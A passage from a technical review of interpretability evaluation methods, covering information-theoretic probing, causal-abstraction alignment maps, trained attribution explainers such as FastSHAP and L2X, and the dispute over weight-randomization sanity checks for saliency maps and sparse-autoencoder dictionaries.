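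Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to limiting the probe. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), where T is the tag, R is the activation and H measures uncertainty in bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the tag. It is defined by the activations and the tags, without reference to a probe.

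A probe's only purpose is to estimate H(T | R). Its cross-entropy, or average error in bits, equals H(T | R) plus a penalty for imperfect predictions, so a better probe always gives a closer estimate. On this view, deliberately weakening the probe makes the estimate worse.

In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which process the activation instead of changing the labels. Processing can only lose information, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)) for any function c. They mainly use a function that replaces the activation with a fixed vector for the word type, which removes the context. The gain is then

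G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

and it shows how much the context contributes. Suppose that "walk" is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. The word alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the activation settles the question, no uncertainty remains and the true gain is 1 bit. An imperfect probe might have a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits on the activations, while the probe on the word vectors has exactly 1. The estimated gain is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out that this error is small when both probes fit their data about equally well, because the two penalties cancel.

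The rule that processing can't add information also applies to the studied model. Its activations are computed from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If the model gives every sentence different activations, they contain exactly as much, whether the network is trained or random. Mutual information therefore can't show what training achieved. Zhang and Bowman's results with 1% of the data show a difference in how easily a probe can extract the information, and any measure of that ease has to take the probe into account.

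Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the probe's effort in the score. They count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorization takes many bits. A table of random tags for 10,000 words, with 45 equally likely tags, takes about 5.5 bits per word, or 55,000 bits in total, whereas a general rule has the same length however many words it covers. One way to calculate the total is to train the probe on a growing share of the data and add up the bits needed for each new portion. If a probe requires many examples, its early mistakes add to the total, so a network like Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM should score badly even if the probe eventually does well.

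### Learned maps from random networks to algorithms

Even a selective probe shows only that the activations contain information, which the network may not use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes this limit and gives its own example of a probe that reads sentiment from a BERT with random weights. Causal abstraction tries to test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations and observing the output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this approach has the same capacity problem.

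The researcher begins with an algorithm that the network might be implementing. One task in the study was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then answers with the other person's name.

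To test the algorithm, the researcher trains an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. The researcher then runs the network on the sentence about Juana and Kristi and on another sentence in which the first person gives something, copies the variable's coordinates from the second run into the first, maps the result back to an ordinary activation and completes the first run. The algorithm predicts that the answer will now be "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. The alignment map is a learned explainer because it is trained to maximize this share.

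Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map may be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always lead to different activations and that, at every layer, some activation produces each possible output. Each activation then identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can in effect compute the required output itself and select an activation that produces it. The proof doesn't cover random networks, which don't solve the task, and the evidence on those is experimental.

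The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a flexible non-linear map, the alignment was perfect for all the randomly initialized models. After training, it was worse for the two smallest models, which never learned the task either. A small network for comparing pairs of vectors gave a similar result. With random weights and the most complex map, the swaps succeeded more than 80% of the time on a task with two possible answers.

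Maps with more capacity could do more of the task by themselves. The largest Pythia model began to solve the task at around step 3,000 of training. Eight-layer maps were nearly perfect at every stage, even for the untrained model. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in the model's training. Linear maps came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. A high score for a linear map therefore depends much more on the model's training than a high score for an eight-layer map does. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may also learn part of it themselves.

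The capacity of the map also affects conclusions about where a computation happens. In the trained vector-comparison network, linear maps recovered the intermediate results from the early layers but mostly failed to in the third. With non-linear maps, the difference between the layers disappeared. One proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small for it, since the activations seemed to contain the necessary information.

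Limiting the maps to linear functions avoids the trivial result but assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations. The assumption is therefore reasonable for language models for now. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards it, but say they can't justify the preference formally and that the older debate about probes never settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity.

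Another check, which needs no assumption about linearity, is to test the explainer on names or words kept out of its training data. Sutter and colleagues' maps had low accuracy on sentences with names that were absent from the maps' training data. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes memorized particular words. A test on new sentences with familiar names would not detect this kind of memorization.

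## Explainers trained to predict attributions, from 2018

An attribution predictor learns to estimate how much each pixel or word mattered to the studied model. Probes are trained on labels that people supply, but nobody has such labels for attributions. The training signal comes instead from repeatedly running the studied model with parts of the input removed.

### One network for every input

FastSHAP shows how these queries become a training signal. At each step, the procedure draws an input x, a class y and a random subset s of the features. It then computes v(s), the model's output for class y when the input keeps only the features in s. The explainer, a network with weights θ, gives an attribution φᵢ for every feature. The attributions of the features in s should add up to the effect that these features have together, and the loss is the average squared error:

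L(θ) = E[(v(s) − v(∅) − Σᵢ∈ₛ φᵢ(x, y; θ))²]

With d features, the procedure draws each subset of size k with probability proportional to 1 / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size, so it draws very small and very large subsets most often. If the attributions must sum to the total effect of all the features, the explainer that minimizes this loss for every input returns the exact Shapley values.

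For the two-weight model and the input (2, 4), the only subsets to draw are the two single features. The trained model gives v = 6 for the first and v = 4 for the second, so the loss is the average of (6 − φ₁)² and (4 − φ₂)², which is zero at (φ₁, φ₂) = (6, 4). With the random weights, the two targets become −1 and 8.

Many networks can't process an input with missing features, so FastSHAP often queries a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the studied model's predictions from incomplete inputs. Anyone who runs a refit test also has to retrain the surrogate, because otherwise the random weights don't affect the loss and the new explainer learns the same explanations as the old one.

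*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) describes amortized explainers that instead learn to imitate rough Shapley estimates, each computed from a small sample of subsets. The errors in these estimates tend to cancel because one network has to fit all of them, but the explainer can still be wrong on a particular input. For a restaurant review that a language model had classified as negative, the amortized explainer missed the words "not amazing", which the full calculation identified as a reason, and wrongly picked out "Better than".

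Masking models produce a mask that covers part of an image. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the problem of finding a mask for one image. If F is the classifier and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, the best mask minimizes

λₒᵤₜ Lₒᵤₜ(F(x ⊙ (1 − m))) + λᵢₙ Lᵢₙ(F(x ⊙ m)) + R(m)

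The first term is small when the classifier's output becomes uncertain without the masked region, and the second is small when the classifier still predicts the class from that region alone. R penalizes large or ragged masks, and the two λ values set the balance between the first two terms. To avoid a separate search for each image, Phang and colleagues replace m with M(x; θ), the output of a small convolutional network, and minimize the same quantity over many images. This network also takes the classifier's activations as input.

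L2X, from 2018, selects features instead of scoring them. A selector network picks a fixed number of features for each input, and a predictor network predicts the output of the model being explained from those features alone. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

### Explainers fitted to one input at a time

LIME also trains an explainer, but a small one for each input. It divides the input into components, such as words or image patches, and creates many variants with some components switched off. It runs the studied model on each variant, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the components present. The linear model's weights are the explanation. For the input (2, 4), the trained two-weight model outputs 0 with both features off, 6 with only the first on, 4 with only the second on and 10 with both on, which gives the weights (6,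 4). The random model outputs 0, −1, 8 and 7, which gives (−1, 8). LIME fits a new linear model for every explanation, so any randomization test of it is a refit test.

Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, adapted LIME to music. Their method, audioLIME, splits a recording into sources such as drums, bass and piano and switches these on and off. With four to six sources, it can try every combination, which removes the sampling noise that makes ordinary LIME unstable. They first tested it on a classifier with a known flaw: drums always accompanied guitars and never pianos in its training data, so it had learned to rely on drums. The classifier was correct on 99.9% of test clips when this pattern held, and on 12.6% when drums accompanied pianos instead. In the second set, audioLIME ranked drums as the most important source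 in over 99% of the clips classified as guitar.

They then applied audioLIME to ten untrained classifiers. They point out that a single explanation reveals little here, because LIME returns weights for any model, and those weights may or may not look reasonable. So they counted how often each source ranked most important across all the test songs. For the trained classifiers it was nearly always the drums, while for the untrained ones the choice looked random. But the count pools all ten untrained networks, so it could also look random if each network consistently favoured one source and the favourites differed between networks. The experiment with the drums is better evidence for audioLIME because the right answer was known in advance.

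In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) compared seven methods on an image classifier after resetting only its last layer. Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time and records the change in the output. The optimized mask comes from a separate search for each image. The counterfactual method searches for a similar input that the model classifies differently, and Greedy-AS, their own method, searches for the features where slight changes most easily alter the prediction. The first column gives the rank correlation between explanations before and after the reset. The second column, from their experiment on handwritten digits, shows how much the set of most important pixels can change when the image changes slightly, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different set).

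| Method | Correlation after the reset | Sensitivity to small image changes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Gradient | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Optimized mask | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| SHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 0.11 | 0.52 |

Hsieh and colleagues conclude from the low correlation that Greedy-AS passes. But three of the four methods with the lowest correlations are also the three most sensitive to small changes in the image, and an unstable method could rank the features differently even if the weights stayed the same. SHAP and Greedy-AS also randomly sample subsets. The comparison doesn't include two runs of each method on the unchanged network, so we can't tell how much of the drop is noise.

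Leave-one-out probably scores high because it replaces a removed pixel with zero, so a pixel that is already black gets an attribution of zero from any model, trained or random. SHAP used the same replacement value but had the lowest correlation of all, which again suggests that noise matters.

In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022) ran a simpler test, randomizing every weight of a small network that detects crosses among other shapes. They reported that LIME, GradCAM and several Shapley-based methods all passed because their maps degraded completely. They judged this from example maps and gave no measurements.

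### Randomizing the model behind a trained explainer

Phang and colleagues' masker uses the classifier's activations, so it can respond to a change in the weights, whereas explainers that use only the input fail a frozen test by construction. They randomized successive layers of their classifier, a ResNet-50, and compared the new masks with the originals. The masks became less similar to the originals as more layers were randomized, which they count as a pass.

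Their description of the test doesn't mention retraining the masker, so it was probably a frozen test. If so, the pass means less than it would for the gradient. The masker had learned to turn the activations of a trained ResNet-50 into masks, and the randomized layers gave it activations unlike any in its training. Most networks would produce a different output for such an input. The result shows that the masks depend on the activations, but not that the masker interprets them correctly. With Nekka and colleagues' explainer, by contrast, the unchanged weights preserved part of the old ranking. A frozen test of an explainer that reads activations mixes the effect of unfamiliar inputs with the effect of unchanged weights, and the similarity score can't separate them.

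Phang and colleagues also tested which of the classifier's layers the masks depend on. They trained separate maskers on different layers and measured how often a box drawn around the masked region failed to locate the object. With only the earliest of the five layers, the error was 48.2%, barely better than the 50.9% from a box around the whole image. With only the last layer, it was 37.9%, even though that layer has a much coarser resolution (7 × 7 positions instead of 56 × 56). The masker therefore relies on what the classifier has computed by its later layers and can't locate objects as well from early activations alone.

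The masker also needed little data. With the same number of training steps, ten training images per class gave an error only 0.7 points higher than the full training set. Refitting a masker on a randomized classifier would therefore need few images, and it would test whether the classifier's outputs shaped what the masker learned, which the frozen test does not show.

As with sparse autoencoders, the tester would need to measure the effect of a new random seed for comparison. Monteiro Paes and colleagues train several amortized explainers that differ only in their seeds and average the variance of the attributions to identify inputs that are likely to get poor explanations. The same measure would be suitable for this comparison.

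Selecting explainers by how well they locate objects can favour those that reflect the studied model less closely. Phang and colleagues also trained a masker against a pool of 30 versions of the classifier, saved while the classifier was learning to handle masked images, to find every region that any classifier might use. When both maskers read the last two layers, this one had a localization error of 33.2%, compared with 36.1% for the masker trained on a single fixed classifier. They warn that the better-scoring masker may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier.

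### Explanations that give away the prediction

Even a refit test can miss a serious failure of trained explainers. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) recall a 2021 finding that L2X and a similar method, INVASE, can encode the label in which features they select, rather than in the content of those features, because the selector and the predictor train together. Suppose the studied model classifies film reviews, and the selector keeps the first word of every review that the model considers positive and the second word of every other review. The predictor can then always recover the model's label from which position is filled, even if the words are "the" and "a".

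*Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery (2019)* demonstrates this with images of the digits 0 to 4, each with four solid rectangles added. A mask can show or hide each rectangle, so there are 16 combinations, enough to encode the five digits. The trained mask model selected rectangles and often left out the digit, yet a classifier that received only the masked images was about 99% accurate. When random transparent patches disturbed the masks, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits.

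An explainer of this kind passes a refit test because the words it selects encode the model's predictions. Say the trained model judges four reviews positive, positive, negative and negative, while the random model judges them positive, negative, positive and negative. The selector keeps words 1, 1, 2 and 2 for the trained model, and words 1, 2, 1 and 2 after refitting on the random one. The explanation changes wherever the prediction does, so the tester correctly concludes that it depends on the weights. But the explanation only repeats the prediction and doesn't show which words led to it. If the selector reads the model's activations, it may be able to compute the new prediction from them and pass a frozen test as well. Comparing scores doesn't reveal the problem either, because the predictor matches each model's output every time.

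REAL-X, from 2021, prevents the code by training the predictor on random subsets of the features instead of the selector's choices. In random subsets, the position of a word has no connection with the class, so the predictor can learn only from the words themselves. Keeping "the" in first position then doesn't improve the selector's results. The 2019 experiment with digits similarly added a randomly placed transparent rectangle to each mask during training, which kept average accuracy above 93% when the masks were disturbed.

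One common way to score explanations is to train a new model on inputs that keep only the features an explainer ranks highest. Jethani and colleagues point out that an explainer can encode the prediction in its choice of features, and the new model can learn this code, which gives the explainer a high score. They instead train a single evaluation model on random subsets of features and use it to score every explainer.

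The weight randomization test cannot show whether an explainer's masks encode the class. Phang and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this question, although they did not design it for that purpose. They removed the most salient pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers on what was left. If the shape of the holes had revealed the class, the new classifiers could have used it to stay accurate. Instead, their accuracy fell steeply, which is some evidence that the masks did not encode the class.

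FastSHAP doesn't train a predictor alongside the explainer, so it can't develop a code in this way. But it explains one class at a time, and Jethani and colleagues show that this also leaks information. In a hypothetical example, half of all patients return to hospital. Sign A is four times as common among those who return, sign B is four times as common among those who don't, and the two are otherwise unrelated. A patient with both signs has a 50% chance of returning. For this patient, an explanation for "will return" that shows only the strongest feature would show sign A, and a reader would put the chance of returning at 80%. An explanation for "will not return" would show sign B, and the reader would put the chance of not returning at 80%. If the explainer receives the true outcome, as in some evaluations, the feature it selects predicts the outcome better than both signs together. Jethani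 and colleagues prove that this can happen because the explanation leaves out the evidence against the class being explained.

They also prove that explanations can't leak the true label on average if they use the model's predicted class instead. For some inputs, though, an explanation may still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. They propose explaining the whole distribution over classes, and offer versions of SHAP and FastSHAP that do this. A randomization test wouldn't reveal the need for this change, because randomizing the weights changes the attributions for sign A and sign B, but the explanation for a class still ranks the evidence in its favour first.

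## The dispute over measuring change between explanations, 2021 to 2024

Most of the tests described so far measure how similar two explanations are. If the similarity is low, the tester concludes that the explanation depends on what the network learned. From 2021, several papers questioned this conclusion because the measured similarity also depends on how noisy the explanations are and which layers the tester randomizes. The dispute concerned saliency maps, but similar difficulties arise with dictionaries and written descriptions.

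### Four measures for maps

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures. The first two are Spearman's rank correlation with absolute values and with signs. For n features without ties, it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two maps. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation.

Suppose four features have the attributions (4, −3, 2, −1) for the trained model and (−4, 3, −2, 1) for the null model. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1, which indicates no change. With signs, the ranks are (4, 1, 3, 2) and (1, 4, 2, 3). The squared differences add up to 20, and the correlation is 1 − 120/60 = −1, which indicates a complete reversal. The maps are still related, since flipping the signs of one gives the other. Unrelated maps give a value near 0.

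The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch. For patches A and B, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ stands for a patch's mean, σ² for its variance and σ_AB for the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The first factor compares overall brightness and the second compares patterns. The index was made for pictures, in which brightness is never negative, and signed attributions can produce odd results. If the four features above form one patch and the constants are negligible, flipping the signs turns both factors into −1, so the SSIM is 1.

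The fourth measure uses histograms of gradients. It records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within small cells of the map, then correlates the records for the two maps. (These gradients run across the picture and are not derivatives of the network's score.)

The choice of measure can decide whether a method passes. Adebayo and colleagues counted GradCAM as a pass, but in their cascading randomization of Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, which failed. A tester who used only SSIM would have rejected all three.

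The tester must also put the maps on a common scale. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each map to the range from −1 to 1, which makes every value depend on the largest attribution. Suppose 99 pixels in a map have the value 1 and one pixel rises from 2 to 10. Dividing by the maximum then lowers the other 99 from 0.5 to 0.1, although their original values have not changed. Dividing by the root mean square lowers them only from 0.99 to 0.71. Binder, Weber and colleagues recommend dividing by the root mean square in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, the most detailed criticism of the check. They do not subtract the mean first, because zero in most maps means no contribution, while the mean has no particular interpretation.

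### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder and colleagues started from a contradiction between the randomization check and a test of faithfulness, which measures whether the regions an explanation ranks highest are the ones that most affect the network's prediction. For 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), they replaced the 30 regions with the highest average attribution, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the image and recorded how far the probability of the class fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the main family of relevance rules, clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the randomization check, guided backpropagation did worse than those last three methods.

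Occlusion is not a neutral way to compare these methods, because blurring removes edges and texture, and guided backpropagation largely reproduces the edges in an image. A plain edge detector might therefore also do well on this test, but the comparison doesn't include one. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces implausible images and that the result depends on what replaces the hidden region. The disagreement shows that at least one of the tests measures something other than explanation quality, but it doesn't show which one.

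Their first explanation is that noise lowers the similarity score. They prove that if two patches have fixed means and their covariance isn't negative, the absolute value of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, and is then at most

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Random numbers meet this condition. With variances of 0.05 and the customary C₂ of 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the bound is about 0.009, so an explainer that returned noise would score nearly perfectly. The same holds for Spearman's correlation under a similar assumption, since unrelated maps have unrelated ranks. Replacing similarity with a squared distance doesn't help, because after scaling by the root mean square, the average squared difference between two unrelated maps with a mean of zero is 2, the largest value possible without negative covariance. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the gradient and integrated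 gradients came close to 2.

Partial noise has the same effect to a lesser degree. Suppose a map consists of a fixed pattern with variance 1, which doesn't depend on the weights, plus noise with variance 9 that differs between the trained and the null model. The correlation between the two models' maps is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The map appears to have changed almost completely, although the fixed pattern, its only readable part, is the same.

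The gradient is computed without random numbers, but in deep ReLU networks it varies so erratically that its statistics resemble those of noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. Repeating the calculation gives the same map, so comparing two runs doesn't reveal the noise. Changing the weights produces a new erratic pattern, which lowers the similarity. This doesn't mean that the gradient ignores the weights, since Nie and colleagues' analysis gives a separate reason for its map to lose the image once the weights are random. But a low similarity score doesn't separate the change due to lost content from the change due to noise, so it is a poor basis for ranking methods.

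### What remains when the top layers are random

The second explanation is that the null model is still partly trained, because a cascade that starts at the output does not reach the lower layers until late in the test. The partly randomized network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random upper ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever g is, so a faithful explanation should give that pixel a low score before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues illustrated this by randomizing VGG-16 above layer 12 with five different seeds. The LRP maps still marked a fish's outline and a golf ball as important, but not a lake surface or grass. An explanation of layer 12 itself, which the randomization had not changed, highlighted the same parts.

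Pixels to which φ does respond also tend to keep their relative importance. Suppose that a neuron receives two groups of non-negative activations, that every activation in the first group is at least K times as large as any in the second, and that the neuron's weights are random with a mean of zero. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group contributes at least as much is no more than

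1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n₁/n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of activations in the two groups. With equal groups and K = 10, this is about 3%. With four times as many small activations as large ones, it is about 6%. Large activations therefore usually dominate whichever weights the tester draws. Binder and colleagues estimated this probability from the activations of their three networks and found low values, partly because many activations are exactly zero (at least 30% in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121).

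The theorem covers a single neuron, and its extension to whole networks is based on examples. Applying it to explanations rather than activations also requires a method that gives larger attributions to larger contributions. Gradient times input, Shapley values and one version of LRP meet this requirement, but the plain gradient does not because it leaves out the size of the activation.

Architectures with skip connections, such as ResNets, preserve even more, because they copy activations past a group of layers and add them back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated with their original values, and the explanation barely changed. LRP can separate the two routes through the block, and the part of the explanation that ran through the skip connection stayed almost the same, while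 the weaker part that ran through the random weights changed a great deal. In this case, an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong about the network.

That last argument applies when the tester randomizes a single layer and leaves the final classifier alone, but a cascade randomizes the classifier first. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tracked the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 during the test and found that it fell to chance, about 0.1%, after the first step. The disagreement is therefore partly about what an explanation should describe. A map of which pixels drive the activations can reasonably stay much the same after that step, but a map of why the network prefers one class to another can't. Binder and colleagues' argument justifies partial similarity, but it does not resolve the problem Sixt and colleagues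 found, that many of these maps hardly depend on which class the user asks about.

Binder and colleagues accept the original principle that changing the weights should change the explanation. They want testers to use the similarity score only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that all show an effect. They warn that anyone who tunes an explainer to do well on this score may end up choosing a noisier explainer. They suggest measuring change only where the trained lower layers respond to the input, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Both refinements must be worked out for each architecture, so the test would lose its generality.

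Randomizing layers from the input upward removes much of the problem, because the strong activations of the trained lower layers disappear at once. Hedström and colleagues compared this order with randomizing from the output downward. Accuracy collapsed equally fast in both, but SSIM generally fell faster when they started at the input, and the explanation methods differed less. Guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected when randomization started at the output, now responded to the weights. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly, so the order of layers is not the main source of the disagreement with occlusion.

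The choice of layer can matter a great deal, as one small example shows. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses 1,000 random masks to explain why a network places two inputs close together or far apart. For a picture of a bee compared with one of a fly, the rank correlations with the original map lay between −0.18 and 0.30 at every step of a cascade in either direction. When only the fourth layer was random, the correlation was 0.92, so a test of that layer alone would have made the method look insensitive.

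### Averaging over noisy inputs

Hedström and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Binder, proposed two repairs, which first appeared in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The smooth version of the test removes noise before comparing the maps. The tester makes N copies of the image, adds a little random noise ηᵢ to each, and averages the explanations:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + ηᵢ; f), (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + ηᵢ; f̂) )

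Here f is the trained model, f̂ the randomized one, E the explanation and ρ a similarity measure (they used SSIM). If the noise in the earlier example is independent between copies, averaging 50 maps reduces the noise variance from 9 to 0.18 and raises the correlation from 0.1 to about 0.85. The higher correlation correctly suggests that the explanation has hardly changed.

Hedström and colleagues tested this averaging on seven explanation methods with 1,000 ImageNet images. As the theory predicts, SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods and barely changed for guided backpropagation and a version of LRP. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The results changed little beyond N = 50, so more copies would not have narrowed the gap much further. Noise biases the check in favour of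 gradients, but most of the difference between methods has another cause.

The procedure multiplies the computation needed for the test by about 50. It also makes it harder to distinguish the gradient from SmoothGrad, which is itself an average over noisy copies of the input. Users of ordinary gradient maps see the noise, so a test that removes it evaluates a different explanation from the one they use.

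### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The efficient version of the test does without a similarity measure. The tester randomizes all the weights at once and calculates

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where e is the original explanation, ê is the explanation of the random model and ξ is the entropy of a histogram. To get ξ, the tester sorts the attributions into B bins by value and computes −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. As *REPEAT* (2024) puts the reasoning, a trained model should give focused explanations with low entropy and a random model should give mostly random ones with high entropy, so a high positive q is desirable.

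If six pixels of an eight-pixel map fall into one bin and two into another, the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the random model's map spreads its eight pixels evenly over four bins, its entropy is 2 bits, and q = (2 − 0.81)/0.81 ≈ 1.5. The test needs only two explanations, so it is fast and the order of the layers no longer matters.

But the efficient version in effect compares a score for how concentrated the attributions are, rather than the attributions themselves, so it no longer tests whether the explanation changed. The histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, so shuffling a map at random gives q = 0. When the weights of the two-weight model from the first section are replaced, its gradient goes from (3, 1) to (−0.5, 2). The gradient is exactly right both times, yet q is again 0, because in each case two features occupy two bins. Expecting the score to rise also assumes that a random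 network has no simple explanation, which is doubtful for convolutional networks, whose architecture alone can produce maps with clear outlines.

Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient version to ten explanation methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best in every setting, and the rankings differed greatly from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation, for example, now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. As a control, they included an explainer that returns random numbers. It ranked lower than in the original test, which is an improvement, but in some settings LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it by small margins. Random numbers have about the same entropy whatever the model, so this control should score about 0. The methods that ranked below it gave maps that became no more complex when the network was fully randomized.

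They compared the tests themselves using a reliability score from 0 to 1. A test scores well if its results stay the same after slight changes to the images or the weights and differ after severe ones. The table shows averages over four groups of explanation methods.

| Data and network | Original test | Averaged over noisy inputs | Rise in complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
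| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

With the small LeNet networks on MNIST, the complexity measure was clearly more reliable. On ImageNet, neither repair gained more than 0.02, less than the typical variation between repetitions. Reliability also does not establish validity, since a test can consistently measure the wrong thing. Hedström and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evaluation. They report that every method they tested changed to some degree under randomization and so passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

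Both kinds of measure remain in use. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of classifiers for satellite and aerial images, combines the complexity measure with a test that compares explanations for two classes. This test uses SSIM and counts low values as good, so noisy explanations have the same advantage.

### The similarity to expect when nothing has changed

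A yes-or-no test needs a threshold, and a similarity of 1 is the right reference point only if the explainer gives the same explanation every time, as the gradient does. For an explainer with random parts, the natural reference is the similarity between explanations from two explainers of the same trained model that differ only in random seed. If that similarity is 0.45 and the similarity between explanations of the trained and null models is 0.40, randomization accounts for a drop of 0.05, rather than the 0.60 found by comparing with 1.

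For maps, this reference depends on both the method and the network. *SAM* (2020) found that masks optimized individually for each image varied with the seed, the blur radius and the number of search steps. The masks were more stable for classifiers trained to withstand small changes to the image. A tester should therefore measure the reference on the network being studied instead of reusing a value from another network.

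Dictionaries require a different measure because their entries have no fixed order. A common choice is the best-match cosine similarity. For each latent in one dictionary, the tester finds the most similar direction in the other, then averages these maxima. Several latents can share one counterpart. Suppose the first dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and the second contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both latents in the first match (1, 0) best, with similarities of 1 and 0.8, for an average of 0.9. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. In the example, (0.8, 0.6) must then pair with (0, 1), with a similarity of 0.6, and the average falls to 0.8. On their real dictionaries, the two approaches gave almost the same results.

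Paulo and Belrose found that two seeds on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, which is the kind of reference value a tester needs. They matched the latents twice, once by the directions used to read the activation and once by those used to rebuild it. The average similarity was 0.72 for latents that had the same counterpart in both matchings and 0.33 for the rest. By comparison, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others in 768 dimensions, the size of this model's activations, has a similarity of about 0.15. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported about 53% for a similar experiment.

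Using more seeds does not remove the problem. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight, and this share was falling so slowly that Paulo and Belrose expect some latents never to have one. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for those that allow more latents to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty shared more latents than those that keep a fixed number active, and earlier studies of small penalty-trained dictionaries on GPT-2 had found over 90% in common. The 42% figure therefore applies only to dictionaries like those it was measured on.

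The same figure can't serve as the reference for every refit test. Two dictionaries for the same network describe the same activation space, so their directions can be compared. A null model with newly drawn weights has its own activation space, where the same direction may mean something else. The best matches between its dictionary and the original network's could then be close to chance even if both had a latent for percent signs. The tester can instead run both networks on the same text and correlate the latents' activity. The comparison between seeds must then use this measure too.

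To compare written descriptions, a tester can ask a person or a language model whether they mean the same thing, or can convert each one to a vector with a separate network and take the cosine similarity. Such a measure has to handle cases like those in Paulo and Belrose, where one pair of matched latents had the descriptions "Percent symbols marking numerical values representing proportions or rates" and "A percentage symbol denoting the proportion of a quantity", which differ in wording but hardly in meaning. The unshared latent for definite articles in legal documents, mentioned in the first section, had a counterpart described as punctuation and short connecting words. These two descriptions differ in meaning, but both concern small grammatical elements, so their cosine similarity might be fairly high.

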